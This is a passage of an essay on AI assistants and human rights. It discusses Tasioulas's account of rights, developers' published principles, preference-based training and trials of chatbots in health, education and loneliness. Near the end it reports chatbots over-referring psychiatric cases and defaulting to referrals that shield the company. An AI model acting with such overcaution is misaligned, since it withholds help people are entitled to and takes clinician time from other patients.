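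An outright ban on relying only on algorithms would apply even to people who consent, so it needs another argument. Shany thinks a person's consent shouldn't be enough to allow exclusive reliance on algorithms in criminal cases or life-and-death medical decisions. One of his reasons, that AI systems can manipulate people into consenting, concerns the person's own interests. Another is that society has a stake in keeping human beings closely involved. On Tasioulas's account, benefits to society can support a duty, but they can't make it a duty owed to the defendant. Perhaps for this reason, Tasioulas also suggests a right to live in a society that leaves enough important decisions to human beings, without specifying which ones.

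Tasioulas warns that people tend to defer to AI systems even when they formally make the final decision. If an official approves whatever the system recommends, a claimant gains nothing from the official's involvement. Shany would therefore extend the right to cover recommendations that people routinely follow, as well as decisions.

For step 3, suppose the invented country receives 20,000 claims for disability benefit a year. If a caseworker spends two hours on each, the claims take 40,000 hours a year, which requires 25 full-time caseworkers working 1,600 hours each. If an AI system decides the claims, one claimant in ten appeals, and each appeal takes a caseworker four hours, the country needs only five caseworkers. The other 20 could help people in other ways. It would be hard to argue that everyone has a right to a human decision on every claim, but a right to appeal would take little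 staff time.

The burden can be heavier in courts. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 80 million in Brazil, and a ban on automation in minor disputes could leave some people waiting years for any decision. Shany accepts automated decisions on matters such as tax rates and parking tickets if people can challenge mistakes. But he thinks the exceptions in European law are too generous. They allow fully automated decisions where a contract requires them, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

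The conclusion at step 4 is that everyone has a right to have a human review any automated decision that seriously affects them, and change it if it is wrong. The right probably goes further for decisions about prison, since the stakes are higher and countries already pay for human judges. Tasioulas says anyone who defends a new right must explain why existing rights are not enough. The right to a fair trial might cover court decisions, but it covers dismissal from a job less well, so there is some case for a separate right.

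The duties fall mainly on the ministry or employer that makes the decision. The developer's part is to build a system that lets officials see what the system relied on and overrule it, and not to advertise it as a replacement for judges if it isn't fit to be one. If a ministry offers no appeals, the developer may have a back-up duty to insist on them as a condition of sale. The developer would lose little by doing so, unless the ministry bought from another company instead.

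### What developers say about human rights

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, says that human safety and human rights "are paramount to OpenAI's mission" and that nobody should ever use the models to facilitate severe harms such as crimes against humanity. These principles apply to all deployments and guide the company's policies as well as the models' behaviour.

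Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, published an 84-page constitution for it in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* says that Anthropic mostly wants Claude to use judgment, and that it reserves fixed rules, or "hard constraints", for some especially high-stakes behaviour. An earlier constitution, from 2023, drew partly on the Universal Declaration. In *Evaluating the New Constitution*, Shany (2026) worries that the new one doesn't name rights explicitly, especially when people use AI systems for surveillance or war.

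In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany also credits Anthropic with unusual openness because the constitution contains detailed guidance and even principles that may be uncomfortable for the company, such as that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of users. *Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, is also free for anyone to copy and reuse, so critics can examine the whole text.

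Comparing the companies takes more than checking who uses the phrase "human rights", because a company could protect a right well without naming it, or say that human rights are paramount and still weigh them against convenience. In the case of Ruth's file, a fixed rule against opening private records comes closer to treating privacy as a duty than an instruction to weigh privacy against usefulness does. Both companies combine fixed limits with more flexible guidance, and the difficult question is which rights the fixed limits protect.

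Naming the rights still helps people outside the company. Someone who thinks OpenAI has violated a human right can point to its statement that human rights are paramount. Shany's complaint about Anthropic is strongest here, because critics can quote less from a general appeal to good judgment. In a comment published by the University of Oxford, he treated the risk as practical, pointing to two events in the weeks after Anthropic released its constitution. These were Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over legal limits on the use of Claude, and the US military's use of Claude for targeting in the war in Iran. He concluded that strong human rights safeguards are important.

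Shany writes in his white paper that some major AI companies also have only very general human rights policies, citing Facebook's corporate policy and Google's AI principles. These companies don't usually provide independent bodies to hear complaints either. Without one, a patient whom a system has passed over can complain only to the company she thinks has wronged her.

### Do private companies have the standing to interpret rights?

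Human rights are abstract, so anyone who applies them has to interpret them. When a developer decides what privacy or free expression requires of an assistant, it may be deciding for hundreds of millions of people who had no say. Gabriel worries about this kind of imposition, and reports that in a review of 84 codes of AI ethics, the largest share came from companies and private industry, and few regions outside the richer countries had much influence.

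Valentini discusses a related objection, which she traces to Rawls. On this view, private associations exist to pursue their members' own ends within fair limits set by the state. If every association had to pursue justice for everyone, people would lose much of the freedom that justice is supposed to protect. A women's association, for example, couldn't keep its purpose if it had to admit men. So perhaps governments should interpret human rights, and companies should obey the law and make products.

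The objection about associations applies to a duty to take over a government's job, but not to the duty not to violate rights, which binds private people too and takes no special standing to obey. A nurse has to decide whether looking at a patient's notes would breach the patient's privacy, and nobody thinks she is usurping a court when she does. A developer can't avoid interpreting rights either, because its system will treat private records in one way or another even if the developer gives no thought to privacy.

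But a nurse's decision affects one patient, while a developer's applies to everyone who uses its system and is much harder to challenge. One answer is to limit what models decide for themselves. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is its own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It wants its models to follow a chain of command that includes the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. But OpenAI still writes the rules at the top of the chain, so this doesn't answer the objection about companies.

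A better answer is to limit which questions companies may settle. Where moral reasoning leaves the content of a right open, as Tasioulas allows, a public body should fill it in if one can. For example, it could decide how long a developer may keep a user's conversations. Companies don't need a public body to establish that helping the police torture people is wrong. Tasioulas also objects to companies that treat "ethics" as another word for self-regulation, and he thinks ethics should guide enforceable law as well. A company that takes rights seriously should therefore support such laws, even if they leave it with fewer decisions to make.

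The developer shouldn't always defer to governments, though. Suppose the health ministry orders it to rank the minority-language speakers last on purpose. If the company refuses, it isn't claiming authority to govern the country, any more than a nurse who refuses to turn the same patients away.

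## Should an assistant serve what people want or what is good for them?

To train an assistant to give good answers, a developer has to decide what makes an answer good. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same request, record which one they prefer, and train the model to give more answers like it. They also write rules for their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but much of what an assistant does reflects what people liked. Tasioulas holds that a person's interests don't depend on what she likes. If someone asks whether her rash is harmless, she may prefer a reassuring answer, but her health depends on an accurate one.

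People usually want roughly what is good for them, so a developer can serve both. The hard cases are when they want something else, or believe an answer has helped them when it hasn't.

### Tasioulas's case against maximising preferences

Tasioulas (2022) writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* that many of the people who shape AI think acting rightly means predicting which act would best fulfil everyone's preferences and then doing it. His main example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* is about keeping advanced AI under control. Economists and governments often use wealth as a substitute for preferences because it is easier to measure.

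Tasioulas asks why, on this view, we shouldn't feed a few Christians to the lions if enough Romans want to watch. Suppose there are ten Christians, and each one's wish to live counts a thousand times as much as a spectator's wish to see the show. With 50,000 spectators, the preferences for the show outweigh those against it by five to one. Giving the wish to live more weight only raises the number of spectators needed to outweigh it.

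This objection is about adding up preferences across people, so it hardly applies when an assistant answers one person's question about a rash. It has more force when developers train the assistant. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer a short, cheerful answer about rashes and 30 prefer one that ends with a list of danger signs. If the developer follows the majority, the assistant will leave out the danger signs for everyone, including the few people whose rash is a sign of meningitis.

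Other objections concern a single person's preferences, which may come from prejudice, false beliefs, or adaptation to oppression. For example, a girl whose village has never sent girls to school may sincerely not want to go. Tasioulas thinks ethics is largely about what our preferences should be, and complains that Russell reaches this question only in the last few pages of his book.

Russell uses "preferences" broadly, to include everything people care about, even in the distant future. He could therefore say that the woman with the rash prefers to stay healthy, and that a falsely reassuring answer doesn't fulfil that preference. Some philosophers similarly count only the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts. Tasioulas mentions such revisions but doesn't discuss them in detail.

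These repairs handle the case of the rash well but the case of the girl less well, since facts alone may not change a preference she formed over her whole childhood. When facts do change what someone wants, they usually do so by giving that person a reason, such as the danger of an infection. Treatment then seems to be good for that person because of the danger, not because they would come to want it. A defender of preferences could answer that danger is bad only for people who care about avoiding it. Neither example refutes that answer, but accepting it makes it hard to explain why the girl is worse off for missing school.

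### Pluralism, procedures and participation

Tasioulas calls his alternative a humanistic ethics. It is pluralist about values, and it holds that procedures matter as well as outcomes and that participation is central to a good life.

His pluralism covers moral values, such as justice and charity, as well as the basic interests. He denies that any one concept, even human rights, can be the key to the ethics of AI. AI affects the environment as well as people, and some important values, such as mercy and solidarity, are not things we have a right to. He also thinks that we often can't measure different values on one scale. Teaching may be a better career for someone than surgery, but several careers may be no worse for her than any other. If she asks an assistant which to choose, it can help her compare them, but there may be no single best one.

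Tasioulas cares about how a decision is made as well as whether it is accurate, so he would judge an accurate machine differently in medicine and in court. In cancer diagnosis, accuracy may be nearly all that matters, so a patient can reasonably be indifferent to whether a doctor or a machine finds the tumour. In criminal sentencing, the procedure matters too, for the reasons he gives for a right to a human decision. Many requests to assistants fall between these cases. Someone who asks whether to leave her husband needs good information, but it also matters that she works out the decision for herself.

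Well-being requires our participation, so others cannot simply produce it in us. If a government put a happiness drug in the water supply, people would feel satisfied without doing anything. But they would lack what matters most on the view Tasioulas takes from Raz, which is successful engagement in worthwhile pursuits. Similarly, if a father asks an assistant to write his speech for his daughter's wedding, the speech may be funnier than his own would have been, and he may be delighted with it, but he misses the good of finding the words himself.

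But people don't need to do everything themselves. In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) welcome machines that take over tedious or dangerous work and so give people time for better things. A father who hates writing may sensibly let the assistant write the speech and spend the afternoon with his daughter. An assistant can't work out from the importance of participation which pursuits matter to this man, and he is usually the best person to ask.

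### The case for giving people what they want

The simplest argument for following preferences is respect for choice. If a man asks for a rich cake recipe and the assistant responds with advice about cholesterol, it treats him like a child, when he is an adult who knows that cake is fattening. He also knows things about his life that the assistant doesn't, such as that the cake is for his mother's eightieth birthday. So even if we care only about his good, his choice is often the best evidence of it.

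The other argument extends the worry about companies interpreting rights. If developers trained assistants to promote people's objective interests, they would also be judging how people ought to live. Ober and Tasioulas explain why people with this worry are attracted to Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which aims to maximise pleasure over pain. It counts everyone's happiness equally and leaves less room for judgement, and so for what Bentham called "sinister interests". For example, a company that claimed to know what was good for people might conclude that using its product more was good for them.

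John Rawls gave a more general version of this worry. He thought reasonable people disagree so widely about ethical truth that nobody should use beliefs about it as premises in political justification. Tasioulas replies that how we should respect people who disagree with us is itself an ethical question, so we can't avoid taking a stand on ethics. This is true, but we can take a stand on respecting people without taking one on whether prayer or chess makes a life better. The worry about companies is mainly that they would take a stand on what makes a life better.

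Training on preferences isn't neutral either. A developer decides whose ratings to collect, and whether people rate an answer as soon as they read it or a month later, when they know whether the advice worked. If it collects only immediate ratings, it has in effect decided that first impressions matter more than results. Still, measuring people's wishes badly is different from setting them aside, because the developer can ask again and people remain the authority on what they want.

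Tasioulas would prefer citizens to have a larger part in these decisions. He complains that corporate, bureaucratic and political elites choose the values built into AI, often with little democratic control. More public involvement would reduce companies' power, but it would not fully answer the objection, because the man who wants a cake recipe may object as much to a majority's view of his diet as to a company's.

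### Autonomy as one of the interests

A pluralist can reply that an objective account of the good doesn't justify imposing it. Autonomy is one of the basic interests, so overriding a person's choice damages part of what makes her life go well. Ober and Tasioulas add that some goods exist only if people choose them. On their Aristotelian view, a virtuous person freely chooses what is right for the reasons that make it right, so coercion cannot make people virtuous. If an assistant tricked a man into visiting his lonely mother, she might enjoy the visit, but he would not have become more considerate.

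Ober and Tasioulas also think that people can live well in very different ways, for example as a research scientist or as a care worker. Since reason often leaves several acceptable options, an assistant can serve people who want different things without ranking their lives. They add that a liberal-minded person tolerates other people's eccentric choices even when those people have no right to demand that tolerance.

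Tasioulas thinks preferring robot friends to human ones is a bad choice, and compares someone who does so with a middle-aged man whose best friend is still his childhood teddy bear. Yet he accepts that we should perhaps respect a free choice of such relationships even if we judge them "deeply deficient". For some people, they may also be the only relationships realistically available. He separates what the law should permit, what a society's moral culture should encourage, and what an individual should do. Someone can therefore think a choice is bad for a person without thinking that anyone may prevent it.

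This answers much of the charge of paternalism, but not all of it. If autonomy is only one interest among several, a large enough gain in health could presumably outweigh it. Someone who believes in respect for choice would say that the man's decision to eat cake shouldn't be weighed against his cholesterol at all, because the decision is his. Tasioulas could answer that others have a duty to respect such decisions, and that this duty excludes reasons like the man's cholesterol. But Tasioulas's account also allows some compulsion, such as a seat belt law, so this answer doesn't settle which decisions are protected.

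Tasioulas also defines freedom to cover only worthwhile options. If someone wants to spend every evening on something worthless, stopping him would take away little of his freedom in this sense. Ober and Tasioulas can still recommend tolerance, but then the reason to leave him alone comes more from other people's virtue than from his interests. Many people would think he has a stronger complaint against being stopped than this allows.

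Another difficulty is that assistants mostly influence people without coercing them. If someone asks what to do on Saturday, an assistant might suggest a film, which she usually enjoys, or a walk with a friend, which would probably be better for her. The assistant has to suggest something, and because she is free to ignore either suggestion, respect for her autonomy doesn't determine which it should favour.

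Over time, an assistant may also affect what people want. Tasioulas worries that people may come to rely too much on machines in deciding what to eat, which newspapers to read and how to vote. Suppose a woman has asked an assistant every day for two years what to cook. Many of her tastes may now come from its suggestions, so an assistant that follows her preferences is partly following its own earlier advice. She might still endorse those tastes, just as people endorse tastes they got from their parents. But we can't assume she would have chosen the same things without the assistant.

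Tasioulas mentions a proposal by the Rathenau Institut, a Dutch research institute, for a human right not to be measured, analysed or coached. Such a right would protect people against unwanted attempts to improve them, though it would need an exception for those who ask for coaching. It would be hard to apply to an assistant, because someone who asks for advice about her diet has already asked for some coaching.

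When an adult chooses among worthwhile options, the pluralist and the defender of preferences should nearly always agree that the choice is hers. They disagree more when someone chooses something to serve an interest and it fails to do so. Experiments can help show how often this happens with assistants.

### Health: what happened when people used chatbots to judge symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read a description of an everyday medical problem, such as a persistent headache, and imagined having it. They then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each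 of the ten cases, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the models to see how well the models did without a human user.

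| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right course of action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants did much worse than the models. Those who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing a course of action, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the people using a model named one, for example, that ratio would mean about 47% of the control group did.

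Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and participants were little better at picking out the correct ones. In one extreme case, two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

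These results show that a knowledgeable assistant may not serve a person's interest in health, but they have limits. The participants were not ill, so they may have tried less hard than someone with a real headache. The cases were common conditions. The models are also old, since the researchers collected data between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but think it is unclear whether people using them would do better too. One of the researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

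Tests of newer models without human users support part of this. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was, especially when the risk was high.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six models on 60 written cases. In free text, the models judged urgency correctly for 84.7% of the cases that included objective medical data but only 72.6% of those that gave symptoms alone. People at home usually have only their symptoms to report. With symptoms alone, the models underestimated urgency slightly more often than they overestimated it, by 103 errors to 94, but with objective data, overestimates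 were more than twice as common as underestimates. How safe a model seems therefore depends partly on how the testers present the cases.

People may be able to learn to use assistants better. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a medical chatbot, whose prototype ran on GPT-4o mini, with 2,113 people from 11 Chinese provinces. Half could also use short lessons, including videos of up to 30 seconds, on matters such as how to start a consultation. The researchers then used the conversations to score each person's awareness of their own health needs on a five-point scale. The average was 2.95 for people with the lessons and 2.34 for those without.

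The lessons helped people aged 40 or over about twice as much as they helped younger people. They helped rural participants less than urban ones, although the researchers designed the chatbot for places with few doctors. Since everyone in the trial had the chatbot, we can't tell whether having it was better than having nothing. The researchers had wanted to compare it with ordinary care, but there were too few doctors, and the available doctors didn't want to record their consultations.

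Participants' average satisfaction with the chatbot was 4.13 with the lessons and 4.05 without them. Relative to how much scores varied between people, the gap in health awareness was about five times as large as the gap in satisfaction. A developer that looked only at satisfaction would have seen that the lessons helped but greatly underestimated how much. This gives developers a reason not to treat immediate approval as a measure of benefit. It doesn't refute the view that informed preferences matter, since people who knew about the difference would probably choose the lessons.

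These trials bear on step 1 of Tasioulas's argument, which requires that having the thing in question serves a basic interest of every human being. Health is clearly such an interest. Bean and colleagues tested whether having a particular tool served it, and in Britain the tool did so no better than a search engine and a good public website. That counts against a right to have an assistant for medical advice there, but not against a right to reliable medical advice.

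The comparison would be different in the region with one nurse for 50,000 people. Tasioulas points out that a robot doctor may be valuable to people who can't see a human one, even if it is decidedly worse. But if those people can already use a search engine, the British results are a reason to check whether an assistant would add anything.

### Knowledge: better practice and worse exams

A person can get a correct answer without understanding anything better. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. During maths practice sessions, one group worked without AI, and the other two used chatbots that ran on GPT-4. One chatbot resembled ordinary ChatGPT, while the other had instructions meant to protect learning, such as giving hints instead of solutions.

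Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, and pupils with the version that gave hints scored 127% higher. In a later exam that everyone took without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm, though its users didn't do noticeably better in the exam than pupils who had practised without AI. The researchers think pupils had used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch.

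Ratings collected after the practice sessions would probably have missed the harm, since pupils who used the ordinary chatbot didn't think that they had learned less. They seem to have believed that they were getting an education as well as an easier time, so they weren't choosing one over the other. Respect for their choice gives little reason to prefer the ordinary chatbot, because they were mistaken about its effects.

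For step 1, the experiment shows that we have to specify what serves the interest in knowledge, since solutions on demand may set it back while hints on demand may do no harm. The experiment covered school mathematics and one generation of models. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but the harm seems to have come from students letting the model do the work, and a more accurate model could make that more tempting.

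An adult who asks for help with a tax form is in a different position, because she may not want to understand tax law and may have little to gain from it. But Tasioulas thinks a loss of skill can matter to people other than the person who loses it. He gives the examples of doctors and pilots who rely on machines and then lack the skills to cope in an emergency. Their patients and passengers would have an interest in their keeping those skills.

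### Friendship: loneliness and its limits as a measure

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, report a four-week randomised experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Participants used GPT-4o by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and had personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones.

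People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less with other people. But the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Everyone had a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether having one left people better or worse off.

On an objective account, loneliness is also an imperfect measure of what matters. A person can feel less lonely because she has found a friend or because a machine has made her forget that she has none. Tasioulas thinks that people in a good relationship value each other for their own sake and freely return each other's affection, which a machine can't do even if it improves its user's mood. He adds that a companion built to its owner's specifications lacks the independence that causes friction between friends. If people got used to such companions, they might begin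 to treat one another as tools too.

This argument is persuasive about what a chatbot can't provide, but it doesn't show that using one is bad for people. Someone can talk to a chatbot in the evening and meet a friend at the weekend. Human company isn't always better. Tasioulas gives the example of an elderly person who needs help bathing and may find a robot less embarrassing than a human carer.

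In *A Human Right against Social Deprivation* (2013), Kimberley Brownlee argues that people have a human right not to suffer a persistent lack of minimally adequate opportunities for decent human contact. People have an interest in friendship, but this right covers only opportunities for contact, so it doesn't require anyone to be your friend. A prison that keeps someone in solitary confinement for years may violate it, and so may the care home that gave the man with dementia a talking machine instead of visitors. A person who sees his friends less because he enjoys a chatbot has lost something valuable, but he still has opportunities for human contact, so he isn't socially deprived in Brownlee's sense.

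### Play and achievement: can they replace work?

Tasioulas begins his discussion of play and achievement with work, citing an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that machines could one day do about 30% of the activities in 60% of occupations. He thinks a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would hardly be enough for people who lost their jobs if work is one of the main ways people take part in building a good life. Work can also give people a sense of accomplishment, teach them responsibility and bring them into contact with others.

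He asks whether most people who lost their jobs could get the same fulfilment from art, friendship, play or religion. He doesn't claim to know, and he argues from the value of these activities without measuring how people fare when they turn to them. If these activities can't give most people the fulfilment that work does, he thinks we should use AI mainly to make work more fulfilling instead of replacing it.

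Tasioulas also raises a problem for this proposal. If we kept some work for people so that they could achieve things, they would know that a machine could have done it as well or better, which might make the achievement feel hollow. Chess suggests that it needn't, because people still admire a brilliant game even though computers have beaten the best players for decades. But players value chess partly for its difficulty, whereas much of the value of a nurse's work lies in the patient's recovery. If a machine could heal patients better, a nurse who insisted on doing the work herself would be putting her own achievement ahead of their recovery.

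An assistant may affect play and achievement differently. It can take over household paperwork and leave someone free to play football with her children. It can also finish the crossword for her, but then she misses the fun of solving it. That loss is small, and she can easily avoid it by not asking. Workers have a harder time avoiding a loss of achievement when an employer decides which tasks to automate.

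### When does a setback wrong someone?

An assistant can set back someone's interest without anyone having wronged her. Lawyers call the loss *damnum* and the wrong *injuria*. Tasioulas gives the example of a robot bodyguard that injures an assassin while protecting an innocent person. The assassin is worse off, but he may have no complaint. Tasioulas thinks a rule against ever harming people would be too strict for robots, because it would forbid acts that wrong nobody.

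If someone follows a chatbot's advice to lie down in a dark room when she should have gone to hospital, her loss is serious. Whether anyone wronged her depends on the later steps of Tasioulas's argument, on who could have prevented the error, and on whether she had described her symptoms.

A trial can't settle this on its own. The 17% difference in exam scores is an average, so some pupils with the ordinary chatbot probably did as well as they would have without it. Averages can show that a product is likely to set back people's interests, and that should strongly influence what its makers do next. But a human right belongs to each individual, and a pupil who learned just as much has lost nothing she could complain about.

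Who owes what also depends on the kind of setback. A school that gave its pupils the ordinary chatbot after learning of the harm might fail in its duty to educate them. An employer who automates an interesting job may owe the worker notice or compensation, but usually not the job itself, for much the same reason that a candidate who loses a fair competition has not been wronged.

Preferences matter even on an objective account of the good. If an adult knows that she will learn less from an assistant that gives her the solutions, and uses it anyway because she is tired, she sets back her own interest in knowledge. Her choice doesn't make the solutions better for her, but it leaves her with no complaint against anyone else. If the company had evidence of the effect and hid it, she would have a complaint, because she could not have knowingly chosen to learn less.

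## How does feasibility limit what an assistant should do?

When the woman asks about her rash, an assistant could reassure her in one line, question her for half an hour, urge her to see a doctor, or order a cream. Any of these might serve her interest in health, but Tasioulas's threshold limits which of them she can claim as a right. A duty to help must be possible to fulfil for everyone who would hold the right, must not undermine the good it provides, and must not burden others too heavily. These limits apply to an assistant's conduct whether the duty belongs to the system or, as seems likelier at present, to the company that built it.

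### Who pays when a machine helps?

If a neighbour rings at three in the morning about a rash that has itched for a week, you can reasonably ask her to wait until breakfast, because you need sleep. An assistant doesn't sleep, and it may have no interests that her call could harm. Many people do want help at night. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night.

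If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that a system without feelings could in principle have a conception of a good life, a future system might have interests, and interrupting it might harm those interests.

The main limit on a person's duty to help a stranger is how much she would have to give up. If an assistant gives up nothing, it may seem that it should do everything it can for everyone. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Anderson and Anderson, 2019) lends this some support. It holds that ethics is about doing the best action in a situation as well as preventing harm, and that machines should also do more than prevent harm. On a strict reading, an assistant that gave the woman a correct answer would still fail her if a longer answer would have been slightly better.

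When the helper has no interests, other people bear the cost of helping. Suppose a quick answer costs 2 cents in computing and a thorough one costs $2. For 10 million health questions a week, thorough answers would cost about $1 billion a year and quick ones about $10 million. The developer would pay at first, and its customers would probably face higher prices or shorter conversations later.

Giving one user more help can also directly leave others with less. Suppose an earthquake leads 3 million people to ask for help at once, and the system can handle only 1 million long conversations. The assistant could give any one of them a long conversation, but it can't give one to everybody, so nobody has a right to one just for being a user. Each person can claim a fair share of the assistant's capacity, which might mean a short answer for everyone and more time for people with injuries.

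An assistant's knowledge also limits its duties. If the woman mentions the rash but not her fever, the assistant can't know that she needs urgent care. But it can ask, so her omission excuses a bad answer only if the assistant asked the obvious questions.

The last limit is the woman's own choice. Drawing on Sen and Nussbaum, London and Heidari (2023) argue in *Beneficent Intelligence* that to benefit someone, an AI system must make her better able to pursue her plans and well-being while upholding her basic rights. They count unjustified paternalism among the ways to fail, along with deception, coercion, exploitation and domination. So if the woman wants only the name of a cream, the assistant may mention the danger signs once, but it shouldn't keep her there for a half-hour interview.

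An assistant's duties to help are therefore more demanding than a person's in one respect, because it can't refuse for being tired, bored or afraid of infection, as a person sometimes can. Any refusal has to be based on the burden that helping would place on others, on what the assistant can't know, or on what the person it would be helping wants.

This still falls well short of taking the best action every time. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist aim for AI, to follow some plausible scheme of values and avoid unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist aim, to follow the best scheme. He thinks we may eventually need to go beyond the minimalist aim, because a safe and reliable system could still be a long way from what is best. Human rights set something closer to a minimum. An assistant could meet every duty that follows from them and still be less helpful than its users would like. Those users would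 have reason to be disappointed, but not to complain that anyone had wronged them.

### Advice, referral and treatment

In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked it about their health every week. By July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at more than 300 million people a week. Both figures come from the company, which says the product supports medical care and doesn't replace it.

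Advice is the easiest kind of help to justify as an assistant's duty to these people, because everyone with access can have it at once and is free to ignore it. But the right advice often depends on facts that the person hasn't mentioned. If someone writes only that she feels dizzy, Hua and colleagues think the assistant should ask for the missing facts and add a brief precaution. In their example, ChatGPT instead told her to sit down, listed more than a dozen danger signs, suggested some common causes and put its questions at the end, where a dizzy person might never reach them.

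The test used 11 models and 269 descriptions of symptoms from various stages of a patient's story. The models had a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do. When the right step was to ask for more information, they did so only 33.5% of the time. Most often they recommended a non-urgent doctor's visit instead. The cases were reconstructed from medical dialogues, and real patients may be vaguer. Asking a question costs the developer almost nothing and takes the person perhaps a minute, so a duty to ask easily passes step 3.

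When an unsure assistant tells someone to see a clinician, the person may lose a day's pay, and the clinician has less time for other patients. The referral can still look safe because it is easy for the assistant and protects the company from blame. Suppose one in twenty of the 50,000 people in the region with one nurse asks an assistant about a symptom each week, and it refers them all to her. That is 2,500 people, but at ten minutes each, she can see only 240 in a 40-hour week, and the sickest might wait behind people with colds.

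Current systems tend to refer too much in some fields. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Nour and Weilnhammer, 2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases, each presented as a single message containing all the relevant facts. The chatbots chose the wrong level of urgency in 786 responses, and in 763 of those the level was too high. They also underestimated 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. Some bias towards caution is reasonable, since a missed emergency is far worse than a wasted appointment. How much is reasonable depends on what other patients lose through unnecessary referrals, and an assistant talking to one person can easily overlook that loss.

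An adult may also decline a referral. If the woman understands that her rash could be serious and decides to wait until morning, the assistant should make the danger clear and tell her what would change its advice. But if she became confused during the conversation, her silence would no longer be a choice, and an assistant that could call for help probably should.

Treatment is harder to justify as a duty because a mistake can injure someone before anybody notices it. Utah is testing a limited form of AI treatment. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first state-approved programme in the United States that lets an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. Doctronic's system may renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high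 blood pressure and diabetes, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctors review its output for the first 250 patients. It may renew only drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, according to TechTarget.

In the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. So out of every 100 requests, the doctors agreed with about 66 renewals and disagreed with six or seven. The sample is small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. A doctor's disagreement also doesn't mean the renewal would have hurt the patient.

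The pilot suggests that an AI system can take on a narrow part of treatment if doctors have already made the diagnosis and remain available. This doesn't give everyone a claim to treatment from an assistant, because treatment also requires a drug, someone to dispense it, and a person or institution accountable for mistakes. In the region with one nurse, a reliable system for renewals might free her to see patients only she can examine. That would be a strong reason for the health ministry to adopt one, but a weaker reason for every assistant to offer renewals.

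### What if a clinician checked every answer?

A developer could make its health advice safer by having clinicians check it. Suppose an assistant receives 10 million health questions a week and a clinician needs ten minutes to review each answer. Reviewing every answer would take about 1.67 million hours a week, or about 41,700 clinicians working 40 hours each. If clinicians reviewed only the 2% of answers where the question looks urgent, the developer would need about 830.

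Suppose each clinician costs $150,000 a year. Reviewing every answer would then cost about $6.3 billion a year, or $12 a question. Reviewing only the urgent 2% would cost about $125 million, or 24 cents when spread over all the questions. A bigger problem than the money is that 41,700 clinicians would be reading answers about sunburn and sore throats when they could be treating patients. A duty to review everything would therefore damage other people's right to health care, and it very probably fails at step 3. A duty to review the urgent questions has a much better chance of passing.

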